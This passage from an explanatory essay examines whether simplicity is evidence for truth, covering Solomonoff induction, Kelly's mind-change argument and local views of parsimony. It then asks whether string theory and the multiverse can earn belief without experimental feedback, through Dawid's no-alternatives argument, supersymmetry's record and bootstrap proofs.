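The computer has to print the whole history, because if it printed only the observations, the two theories would have the same output and therefore the same description length. Solomonoff wanted to predict the next symbol in a sequence, and for that we add the weights of all the programs that give the same output. Using his weights to decide which of two empirically equivalent theories is true goes beyond what his method was meant to do.

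### The choice of language

A program's length also depends on the programming language. The standard reply is the invariance theorem. For any two general-purpose languages U and V, there is a constant *c* such that, for every output *x*,

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c

where K is the description length in each language. The reason is that we can write a translator for V in the language U, and *c* is the length of the translator. It stays the same however long the output is, so for very long outputs it hardly matters which language we use.

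The choice of language can greatly affect a comparison between two particular theories. If paleontology's history needs 1,000 bits in one language and Satan's needs 1,020, we can design a new language in which the program "1" prints Satan's history. Any program that begins with 0 does whatever the rest of it would have done in the old language. Satan's history now takes 1 bit and paleontology's takes 1,001, so the odds are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ to 1 in favour of Satan. The invariance theorem still holds, because no output's description length has changed by more than 1,019 bits.

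Nobody would design such a language except to make this point, and a defender of Solomonoff can say that we should use a natural one. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, allows that there may be a good argument for a most natural language, but says it would have to come from outside Solomonoff's theory. He notes that, for a given output, the difference between two languages can be "literally anything". Kelly finds it hard to see how arbitrary conventions about how computers read symbols could help anyone find the truth about particles or galaxies.

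Another reply is that predictions based on different languages come closer together as data accumulate. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2023) argues that this reply conflicts with the usual way of handling another problem. No program can calculate Solomonoff's probabilities exactly, so people use computable approximations, but these don't always converge. Convergence wouldn't help with empirically equivalent theories anyway, because they already agree on every prediction, and more data can't bring together two people who rank them differently.

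### Whether Solomonoff's success supports simplicity

Solomonoff's method has a remarkable guarantee, which some people take as a justification of Ockham's razor. Slides by Sterkenburg, *Occam's data-compressor*, set out the argument:

1. Predictors of Solomonoff's type prefer simplicity.
2. They are reliable in essentially every case.
3. So predictors that prefer simplicity are reliable.

The second premise rests on a theorem about combining many hypotheses. Suppose a predictor gives some weight to every pattern a computer could generate. If one of these patterns is true, the predictions will eventually become accurate. If the true pattern starts with weight *w*, then by a standard measure of error, the predictor's total error exceeds that of someone who knew the pattern all along by at most −log₂ *w* bits. For a weight of one in a million, that is about 20 bits.

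This theorem doesn't require short programs to have more weight. Someone could give half the weight to a program a million bits long and divide the rest in any way that gives every other program some weight. Her predictions might be worse for a long time, but they would also become accurate. Sterkenburg concludes that the reliability comes from including every computable pattern, and that it isn't clear what Ockham's razor adds.

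The guarantee also depends on the world following a pattern that a computer could generate. Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, argues that the apparent preference for simplicity is really this assumption. The argument for simplicity assumes that the world is of a kind for which the method works, although it was meant to justify the method without assuming anything about the world.

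No method that anyone could run has this guarantee, as Hilary Putnam showed in 1963. Given any computable method of prediction, we can write a program that works out at each step which symbol the method assigns the higher probability, and prints the other one. The resulting sequence follows a definite rule that the method never learns. Every usable method therefore favours some patterns over others, and Sterkenburg thinks asking which patterns suit the problem at hand is more helpful than looking for a universal preference.

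### Changing your mind as little as possible

Kelly thinks that simplicity can't indicate which theory is true, because someone who always prefers the simple theory will prefer it whether or not the truth is simple. But he argues that simplicity can still help us find the truth.

He imagines a machine that occasionally emits a particle. It will emit only finitely many, but nobody knows how many or when the last one will come. A scientist has to work out the total. If she follows Ockham's razor, her answer is always the number she has seen so far, so she changes her mind at most once per particle.

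Suppose instead that she has seen two particles and guesses three. If no more appear, she must eventually go back to two, or she will never reach the truth. If a third particle then appears, she has to return to three. She has changed her mind twice, where a follower of Ockham's razor would have changed it once. She might be lucky and avoid this, but Kelly's claim is only about the worst case. He proves that in problems like this, anyone who departs from the simplest answer risks an unnecessary change of mind.

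Kelly compares Ockham's razor to a local resident who sends every lost driver to the same highway entrance. She doesn't know where they live, but drivers who ignore her may have to turn around and come back.

Fitzpatrick (2013), in *Kelly on Ockham's Razor and Truth-Finding Efficiency*, objects, much as Salmon did to Popper, that Kelly's argument gives us no confidence in what the simplest theory predicts. People boarding a plane want to know that the theory of flight will hold today, not that engineers will change their minds as few times as possible before they find the true theory.

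Kelly's argument also doesn't apply to empirically equivalent theories, as Fitzpatrick points out. It compares only methods that are sure to reach the truth in the end, and no method can be sure of doing so if the data will never rule out a false rival. Kelly accepts this, and says that in such cases Ockham's razor can lead us only to a theory that gets all the observations right. For example, someone who believes that Satan copied paleontology's predictions perfectly will have to change their mind only if paleontologists have to change theirs.

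### Past success and basic principles

Many scientists would say they trust simple theories because such theories have usually succeeded. On this view, scientists learned the preference from experience. If all the basic constituents of the universe came in pairs, they might have learned to prefer theories with pairs in them.

It is hard to tell how good simplicity's record is as a guide to truth. In the eighteenth century, the naturalist Buffon noticed that regions separated by natural barriers have different species, though some species also live on remote islands. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace explained this by natural selection and by the spread of species, sometimes on ocean currents or floating ice. Others proposed ancient land bridges, and in the 1950s Léon Croizat argued that changes in the Earth's crust had divided populations that once lived together. Darwin's theory was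 simpler, and he complained that the land-bridge theories went beyond legitimate science. Geologists have since established that the continents move, so at least some of the extra processes proposed by Darwin's rivals were real.

Even a perfect record for simplicity wouldn't include empirically equivalent theories, because nobody has ever found out by observation which of two such theories was true. A defender can answer that we always have to extend what we have learned to cases we haven't checked. But the record fits "simpler theories are usually true where we can check" just as well as "simpler theories are usually true". If we prefer the second claim because it is simpler, we are assuming what we wanted to show. The same difficulty arises for the conservation of energy beyond the cosmic horizon.

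The philosopher Richard Swinburne holds that simplicity is evidence for truth. He calls this "an ultimate a priori epistemic principle", meaning that we know it without learning it from experience and that nothing more basic supports it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy comments that such a defence can be hard to distinguish from having no defence.

Swinburne's position has some support, because justifications have to stop somewhere. People who reject every preference for simplicity have trouble explaining why they expect gravity to remain attractive after 2100, which almost everyone expects without being able to prove it. But even if we accept some preference for simplicity, we would still need to know which kind of simplicity matters. To apply the principle to many-worlds, we would need to know whether having one fewer law is better evidence of truth than having far fewer worlds.

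### Simplicity as a stand-in for other facts

Sober doubts that every use of Ockham's razor has the same justification, and thinks parsimony can be a good guide for different reasons in different subjects. One of his examples is Francis Crick's argument that all living things share a common ancestor. Nearly all organisms use the same genetic code to translate triplets of DNA letters into amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. Crick thought that many other codes would have worked just as well, and that a change to an organism's code would probably harm it. We would therefore expect organisms to share a code if life began once, whereas a shared code would be an extraordinary coincidence if life began 27 separate times.

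One origin is more parsimonious than 27, and the evidence favours it, but that support depends on facts about biology. If only one genetic code could work, organisms with separate origins would share it too, and the shared code would not be evidence for a single origin.

Norton similarly thinks that when an appeal to simplicity succeeds, it stands in for background facts about the subject. For example, astronomers working out the path of a new comet start with an ellipse, a parabola or a hyperbola. They have a better reason than simplicity for choosing these curves, because Newton's theory implies that a body moving under the Sun's gravity alone will follow one of them or, in rare cases, a straight line.

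Background facts can sometimes favour a simpler theory even over a rival designed to make the same predictions. Suppose either one unseen planet or two could explain an irregularity in another planet's orbit. The two would have to move in a very restricted way to have the same effect as one. Astronomers know enough about orbits to say that most pairs of planets wouldn't move that way, so they can give the two-planet theory a low prior probability.

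The background facts that favour dinosaurs are about how fossils form. We know nothing comparable about how deceivers bury bones, so we can't say how many of them would bury the fossils that paleontologists predict. People who will reason from how fossils form to the distant past don't need a general rule about simplicity. If they refuse to reason this way, they have no reason to believe in dinosaurs, but they also have no reason to expect the next rock to contain the fossils paleontologists predict.

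The local view is much less helpful in the case of the drifting universe. Nobody has compared universes to see how many of them drift, so there are no background facts on which to base a prior. A physicist can leave absolute velocity out of the theory, following the razor of silence, but has no reason to assert that the universe is at rest.

In his 2026 entry, Sober reports that philosophers still disagree about Ockham's razor. Some think it is bunk, others think it is indispensable, and some defend particular uses of it while doubting others. One of its main uses is to infer a common cause from a correlation. Sober concludes that when this inference is plausible, it usually rests on empirical assumptions.

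If he and Norton are right, supporters of many-worlds can't rely only on the theory's short list of laws. They also need facts about physics that make a law of collapse or a guiding equation unlikely. Yudkowsky's complaint that collapse would be unlike any other fundamental law is an argument of this kind. But the laws he compares it with are only those found so far, and physicists disagree about how much they can infer from those laws about what happens in a measurement.

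## Whether a theory can earn belief without experimental feedback

Physicists sometimes have to decide how far to trust a theory long before anyone can test it. They disagree most strongly about string theory and the cosmological multiverse. Ellis, Silk and Baggott object to calling such ideas science, but a physicist can ask how likely the ideas are to be true without settling whether they count as science.

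### What string theory claims

According to string theory, what look like point particles are tiny vibrating strings, and each kind of vibration gives a different kind of particle. Wolchover (2026), in *Are Strings Still Our Best Hope for a Theory of Everything?*, traces the theory to 1968, when Gabriele Veneziano found a formula for the behaviour of particles called hadrons. Other physicists realised that the formula described strings. Hadrons turned out to consist of quarks, but the mathematics could also describe every elementary particle, including the graviton, the hypothetical quantum unit of gravity. Physicists badly want a quantum theory that includes gravity, so many took up string theory.

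String theory requires ten dimensions of spacetime, and theorists suppose that six of these are curled up too small for us to notice. The strings and the extra dimensions would be detectable only at distances of around 10⁻³³ centimetres. Probing shorter distances takes more energy, and according to Caltech's *String theory emerges from almost nothing*, a direct test would require a particle collider the size of a galaxy. *From S-matrix theory to strings* (2024) recounts that Paul Ginsparg and Sheldon Glashow were already complaining in 1986 that nobody could bridge the gap between strings and the particles we observe.

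A second difficulty is that string theory's six extra dimensions can curl up in at least 10⁵⁰⁰ ways, each giving a universe with different properties. Physicists call this collection the landscape, and nobody knows which of these universes, if any, is ours. *Particle physics* (2025) states that the theory "never made any unambiguous prediction". Wolchover's impression is that the typical theorist at a prestigious university still thinks it has a good chance of being at least partly right.

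### How inflation could produce other universes

Many cosmologists think a high-energy field drove inflation in the early universe. In the version called eternal inflation, a random quantum process makes the field drop to a lower energy in some places. Wherever this happens, a bubble forms and grows at nearly the speed of light. The space between the bubbles expands even faster, so they never fill it, and new ones form forever. Our universe would be the inside of one bubble. If the string landscape is real, other bubbles might have different particles and forces.

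Supporters say we can test this multiverse indirectly, because it follows from theories that we can test in other ways. Yudkowsky used the same reasoning to argue that his spaceship still exists beyond the cosmic horizon. But the ship's survival follows from laws that physicists have tested very thoroughly, whereas the multiverse needs several further assumptions. Inflation is eternal only for some fields, and many candidate fields still fit the data. Suppose you give inflation an 80% chance of having happened, a 50% chance of being eternal if it did, and a 50% chance of producing bubbles with different physics if it was eternal. The probability of a multiverse with varying physics by this route is then 20%, even though you are fairly confident that inflation happened.

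The link between string theory and the multiverse is also weak. Alonso-Serrano and Jannes (2019), in *Conceptual challenges on the road to the multiverse*, report that only very specific versions of string theory may allow inflation. Some theorists also suspect that most of the string theory landscape is inconsistent. If only one configuration survives, string theory does not provide a collection of different universes.

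A circular mark in the cosmic microwave background, left by a collision with another bubble, would be much more direct evidence. In 2011 Stephen Feeney and colleagues published a search for such marks in seven years of WMAP satellite data. They found no good reason to add collisions to the standard account, and concluded that the average number of detectable collisions on the whole sky was below 1.6, at 68% confidence. This loose limit still allows a collision or two.

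We learn much less from seeing no bubble collisions than we would from clearly detecting one, because bubbles may form too rarely for us to see any collisions. Carroll says physicists have almost no firm ideas about the high-energy physics that determines how often bubbles form.

### Weinberg's prediction

The multiverse also has one famous numerical success. The cosmological constant is the energy density of empty space, and simple estimates from quantum theory are roughly 10¹²⁰ times too large. In the 1980s many physicists assumed that some unknown principle made it exactly zero.

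In 1987 Steven Weinberg asked what we should expect if the cosmological constant varied from one universe to another. A large positive constant pushes matter apart before gravity can gather it into galaxies, so no one would exist to measure it. Astronomers had already seen quasars from a time when the universe was less than a fifth of its present size and matter was over 150 times denser. The energy of empty space doesn't thin out as space expands, so it could be a hundred times denser than matter is today and still have let those quasars form. Since observers don't need the constant to be much smaller than this, Weinberg thought a value far below the limit would count against his explanation.

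In 1998 astronomers found that the expansion of the universe was accelerating, which implied a vacuum energy density about twice the density of matter. Weinberg, Hugo Martel and Paul Shapiro calculated that between 5% and 12% of observers would find a value that low. The observed value was above zero and smaller than Weinberg's argument suggested, though not absurdly so.

The upper limit on the cosmological constant follows from the fact that galaxies exist, whether or not there are other universes. The expectation that the constant should be fairly near that limit depends on a multiverse, and it also assumes that nothing else varies between universes. If some universes begin with matter ten times more unevenly spread, galaxies can form there with a constant a thousand times larger, and our value then looks strangely small. Alonso-Serrano and Jannes doubt that such reasoning has yet produced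 any real prediction.

A deeper difficulty is defining what "most observers" see. Eternal inflation produces infinitely many observers who measure a small constant and infinitely many who measure a larger one. To compare them, cosmologists need a rule called a measure, and different rules give different answers. Similarly, the fraction of whole numbers that are even depends on the order in which you list them. In the usual order, half are even. If you list them as 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, 9, 11, 6 and so on, with two odd numbers before each even one, every number still appears exactly once, but only a third of any long stretch is even.

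One natural measure counts everything that has happened up to some time, then lets that time increase. But the number of bubbles grows so fast that at any moment nearly all of them are very young, so by this measure a typical observer should live in a much younger universe than ours. Cosmologists reject the measure for that reason and have tried others. Changing the measure is sensible if it is part of the theory they are testing. But if they keep changing it until it agrees with what we see, the agreement is no longer evidence for the multiverse. Weinberg assumed that, within the narrow range that allows galaxies, every value of the constant is equally common. Nobody can justify that assumption without choosing a measure.

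### Dawid's three arguments

The multiverse has at least a few observations to argue over. String theorists have none that bear on strings directly, and the philosopher Richard Dawid has tried to explain why they might still be reasonable to trust their theory. Dawid (2017), in *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics*, describes three arguments:

1. Scientists have looked hard for another theory that solves the same problem, and have found none.
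2. The theory unexpectedly explains things that its inventors weren't trying to explain.
3. Similar theories in the same field have tended to succeed once someone tested them.

String theory's best example of matching an independently derived result came in 1996. Andrew Strominger and Cumrun Vafa built a model black hole from the theory's ingredients and calculated its entropy by counting their possible arrangements. They got the same formula that Jacob Bekenstein and Stephen Hawking had derived from thermodynamics in the 1970s.

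Dawid thinks all three arguments work by suggesting that few rival theories are possible. If so, scientists would probably fail to find others, each theory would have to solve several problems, and the theories they found would often turn out to be right. Alone, each argument is weak. Scientists may have found no rivals because they weren't clever enough, or a theory may connect two problems only because the problems were already related. Past successes are also little evidence for a new theory that is very different from the old ones, as string theory may be. But Dawid thinks the arguments can support one another, and that string theory needs all three.

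He doesn't count elegance as a fourth because he thinks it is too vague, and because someone who infers truth from beauty has to assume the connection without observing anything in the world. Strevens might answer that a record of how beautiful theories have fared would also be an observation.

Dawid uses "confirmation" in the Bayesian sense, so "non-empirical confirmation" of a theory means only that its probability goes up. Ellis and Silk took the term to mean that the theory needed no further tests. Dawid says that nobody in any field has ever conclusively confirmed a theory by non-empirical means.

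Dawid's three arguments also concern whether a theory is "viable", not whether it is true. A theory is viable if its predictions agree with all the data anyone could collect within some range, such as particle collisions up to a certain energy. The planted-fossil story is as viable as paleontology, so the arguments give no reason to prefer one to the other.

### When failure to find a rival is evidence

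Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, prove that failure to find a rival can make it more probable that a theory will agree with all past and future observations. They count theories that make identical predictions as one theory, so for their purposes Bohm's mechanics and the Copenhagen interpretation are not rivals. Their proof needs five assumptions:

1. Once you know how many rivals exist, the failure to find one tells you nothing more about whether the theory is right.
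2. The number of rivals is independent of how difficult the search is. Difficulty covers everything else that affects the search, including the scientists' cleverness and their computers.
3. More rivals never make failure more likely, and greater difficulty never makes it less likely.
4. More rivals never make it more likely that the theory in hand is right.
5. You are unsure how many rivals there are, and for at least two of the numbers you consider possible, the smaller one makes both failure and the theory's success more likely.

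The proof works even if you think there may be infinitely many rivals, as long as you aren't certain that there are. *A note on “The no alternatives argument”* (2014) shows that the second assumption isn't needed.

Whether the effect is large enough to matter is another question. Suppose a physicist thinks there is a 20% chance that her theory has no rivals, in which case it is 90% likely to be right. Otherwise it has many, and is 10% likely to be right. Its probability is then

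0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26

She also thinks the search is equally likely to be hard or easy. If there are many rivals, a hard search has a 90% chance of missing them all and an easy one has a 10% chance. When her colleagues search and find nothing, the probability that her theory is right rises from 26% to 37%, but the probability that the search is hard rises from 50% to 77%. Dawid and colleagues concede that this failure may be stronger evidence that the problem is too difficult for today's physicists than that the theory is right.

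If she had known the search was easy, her confidence would have risen to 67%. If she had instead started by thinking there was only a 1% chance that there were no rivals, her confidence would have risen only slightly, from 10.8% to 11.6%.

Menon (2018), in *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument*, objects on these sorts of grounds that the proof can't guarantee more than a negligible effect. Dawid (2021), in *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, replies that the starting beliefs needed for a significant effect are plausible in a successful research field, which makes the field's past success very important. Dawid and colleagues had already suggested estimating the number of rivals from the track record of similar theories, so we need to examine that record.

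### The record

Dawid's favourite case is the Higgs boson. Theorists proposed the Higgs mechanism in 1964 to explain how certain particles could have mass. From the 1980s particle physicists were confident in it, largely because no alternative seemed to work. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) found the boson in 2012. Dawid notes that physicists had trusted the general mechanism, not any one version of it.

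Gravitational waves are a similar case, since hardly any physicist still doubted them when detectors finally picked them up.

Physicists were justified in believing in the Higgs boson and gravitational waves before detecting them, but they already had plenty of feedback. In 1983 experimenters found the W and Z particles with about the masses that the theory of the Higgs mechanism required. From 1974 astronomers watched a pair of neutron stars spiral towards each other, losing energy at the rate that general relativity gives for gravitational waves. In each case physicists were extending a well-tested theory by one step, whereas string theorists are asking for trust in a theory that has passed no such tests.

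Particle physicists did much worse with naturalness, the idea that a good theory shouldn't depend on huge numbers cancelling almost exactly for no reason. Quantum effects should push the mass of the Higgs boson up enormously unless something cancels them. Supersymmetry's partner particles would cancel them, but only if the particles aren't too heavy. Many physicists therefore expected the LHC to find these particles.

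The LHC has not found the partner particles that supersymmetry predicts. Dawid and Wells (2024), in *A Bayesian Model of Credence in Low Energy Supersymmetry*, put the lower limits on their masses very roughly at 0.5 TeV for partners not affected by the strong nuclear force and 3 TeV for those that are. (A proton's mass is a little under 0.001 TeV.) These limits are well below the nearly 14 TeV at which the LHC collides protons because the quarks and gluons that actually collide carry only a fraction of that energy. Heavier partners could still exist, but the heavier they are, the less they would help solve the problem that led physicists to expect them.

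Dawid and Wells nevertheless argue that physicists have overreacted. They calculate how confident three imaginary physicists should be that supersymmetry appears at fairly low energies:

| Physicist | Before the LHC | After the LHC |
|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 82% | 61% |
| Moderate | 69% | 54% |
| Pessimist | 22% | 19% |

In Dawid and Wells's model, the main support for supersymmetry comes from the strengths of three forces rather than from naturalness. If the partner particles it predicts exist, those strengths almost exactly meet at one very high energy, as theories that unify the forces would lead us to expect. Supersymmetry also predicted a fairly light Higgs boson, which the LHC found. Dawid and Wells add that it hardly matters whether the odds of a coincidence are one in 10⁴ or one in 10¹⁶, because there is usually at least a 1% chance that it has an explanation nobody has thought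 of, which limits what the coincidence can prove.

Their result is mild largely because they give even odds to "split" supersymmetry, a version in which some partners are too heavy for the LHC and which mostly fails to solve the naturalness problem. Finding no partners can then at most halve the odds on supersymmetry. A physicist who had given the split version only a 10% chance would have to cut those odds tenfold. Anyone who announced beforehand that the LHC would very probably find superpartners should make a cut closer to tenfold.

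There were other failures. The cosmological constant was already a problem for naturalness, because it is tiny and nobody knows what cancels the large contributions expected to it. In 1974, Glashow and Howard Georgi proposed an elegant theory unifying three of the forces, but its simplest version predicted a rate of proton decay that experiments ruled out in the 1980s.

*What Naturalness Measures* (2026) argues that Dawid's arguments cannot fully defend naturalness, because a record of past success supports only the part of naturalness that already had a sound basis, not the aesthetic preference that critics object to.

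These cases are too few and too selectively chosen to give a success rate for untested theories. But they suggest that physicists are more reliable when they extend a theory that has passed tests than when they rely on a sense of what a good theory should look like. String theorists do some of both. They start from quantum mechanics and relativity, which have passed every test so far, and apply them at energies far beyond the reach of any experiment.

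### Observations that might refute string theory

More tests would help, and physicists have recently proposed some that don't need a collider the size of a galaxy. In *How to Falsify String Theory at a Collider*, Baumgart, Christeas and colleagues (2024) looked for a result that string theory can't accommodate. Physicists group together particles that the weak nuclear force can turn into one another. The electron and its neutrino, for example, form a group of two. In the simplest string models, a particle's group depends on where the two ends of a string attach, which allows only small groups. More complicated models can produce larger groups, but as far as Baumgart and colleagues know, the particles in them always come with lighter particles in smaller groups.

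They therefore propose looking for a group of five with no other new particles alongside it. If the LHC produced one, a charged member would typically travel about two centimetres and then turn into an invisible neutral one, leaving a track that ends abruptly. Using an earlier search for such tracks, they calculate that a group of five must have a mass above about 0.675 TeV. An upgraded LHC might reach 0.8 TeV. But if these particles make up dark matter, as some physicists have suggested, their mass should be about 14 TeV.

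Baumgart and colleagues admit that they have no proof that string theory forbids such a group, only that nobody has found a way to get it. If the particles turned up, string theorists would look for a way, and it would be hard to say when they should stop. Still, Baumgart and colleagues have done what Popper asked of the psychoanalysts by naming in advance an observation that they would count against the theory itself.

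So far the test gives string theory almost no support. The Standard Model of particle physics doesn't contain a group of five either, so finding none is about equally likely whether or not strings exist.

Other proposals concern the axion, a hypothetical low-mass particle. Reig and Weigand (2025), in *Testing the Heterotic String with the Axion-Photon Coupling*, consider a related particle that interacts with light unusually strongly for its mass. Its discovery would rule out theories that unify the forces, including some string models, though Reig and Weigand also study a possible loophole. King's College London's *String theory finally testable with power of AI* describes a survey of millions of ways to curl up the extra dimensions. Only some of these would fit the result if a particular experiment detected an axion. Such discoveries would shrink the landscape, but string theory could survive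 the loss of a great many models.

### Arguments that nothing else would work

Some theorists have tried to support string theory by proving that it has no rivals. They use a method called the bootstrap, in which they start from general principles and work out which theories satisfy them all. One such principle is that the probabilities of all possible outcomes must add up to 1.

In August 2025 Clifford Cheung and three colleagues added an assumption called ultrasoftness, which roughly means that nature has no infinitely small distances. From this and one more technical assumption, they showed that particles must scatter according to Veneziano's formula or a similar one for closed loops of string. The mathematical physicist Peter Woit called this "sophistry", because physicists already knew that strings are ultrasoft.

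In January 2026 Henriette Elvang and two colleagues reached Veneziano's formula without assuming anything like that. They started from an ordinary particle theory with the maximum possible supersymmetry. Their result is harder to dismiss as circular, but our world doesn't have that much supersymmetry, and the calculation leaves out some rarer ways particles scatter. Pedro Vieira, who worked on an early result of this kind, suspects that the same is true of the real world but says it may be impossible to prove.

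Other physicists question the assumption, common to all these calculations, that particles scatter in flat space. Astrid Eichhorn, who works on a different approach to quantum gravity, says that spacetime at such tiny distances may be so far from flat that it is meaningless to talk about such scattering. Grant Remmen, one of Cheung's co-authors, answers that any complete theory of quantum gravity should still describe what happens where space is flat.

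These proofs improve on the argument from failed searches, because a proof that no rival exists can't be due to a lack of cleverness. But it only rules out rivals that satisfy the assumptions. If the assumptions A really do imply string theory S, then

P(S) ≥ P(A)

If the assumptions imply string theory, anyone who gives them a 30% chance of all being true must give string theory at least 30%. But someone who gives string theory a 5% chance can consistently give the assumptions no more than 5%. The proofs are therefore most persuasive when people accepted the assumptions before knowing what they implied. The theorists also derive only a formula for how particles scatter, which is much less than the whole theory.

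The publicity for these results has varied more than the mathematics. Physics World's *String theory may be inevitable as a unified theory of physics*, on earlier work by Cheung's group, says there is striking evidence that string theory could be the only viable theory of everything. APS's *Can String Theory Be Explained with No Strings Attached?* (2026), on a bootstrap result, says only that a few assumptions may lead to a string description of certain high-energy processes. Cheung told Physics World that his work can't verify string theory and that experiment has to decide. Wolchover found that several of the researchers were agnostic about whether the theory is true.

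### Believing a theory and paying for it

Physicists who are agnostic about string theory can still have good reasons to work on it, and Dawid lists some. A young physicist may choose the most popular theory because it offers the best chance of a job, or an unpopular one because she could lead the field. It may also be more efficient to finish developing an existing theory than to look for another.

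Dawid thinks these reasons have limited force, because they conflict with one another and physicists commit strongly to a theory mainly because they think it is likely to be right. He also contrasts fundamental physics with medicine, where people care about a hypothesis because it might lead to a cure. Physicists want to know what the world is like, so a well-founded probability is worth having for its own sake. For example, we value knowing that a comet probably killed the dinosaurs, even if nobody ever settles the matter.

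A funding agency should consider more than how probable a theory is. A theory with a 10% chance of being right may deserve support if success would matter enormously, and one with a 60% chance may not if nobody can think of anything useful to do next. The tenth team working on the most probable theory will usually add less than the first team working on another. So it can make sense to fund tests of a theory that one expects to fail.

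Funding also affects what physicists are entitled to believe. *No alternative to proliferation* (2017) critically assesses Dawid's arguments and argues for developing many competing theories. Dawid's argument that a theory gains support from its lack of rivals depends on people having looked for rivals. If universities hire mostly string theorists because string theory has no serious rivals, few people will be left to look for them, and the failure to find any will be very weak evidence that none exist.
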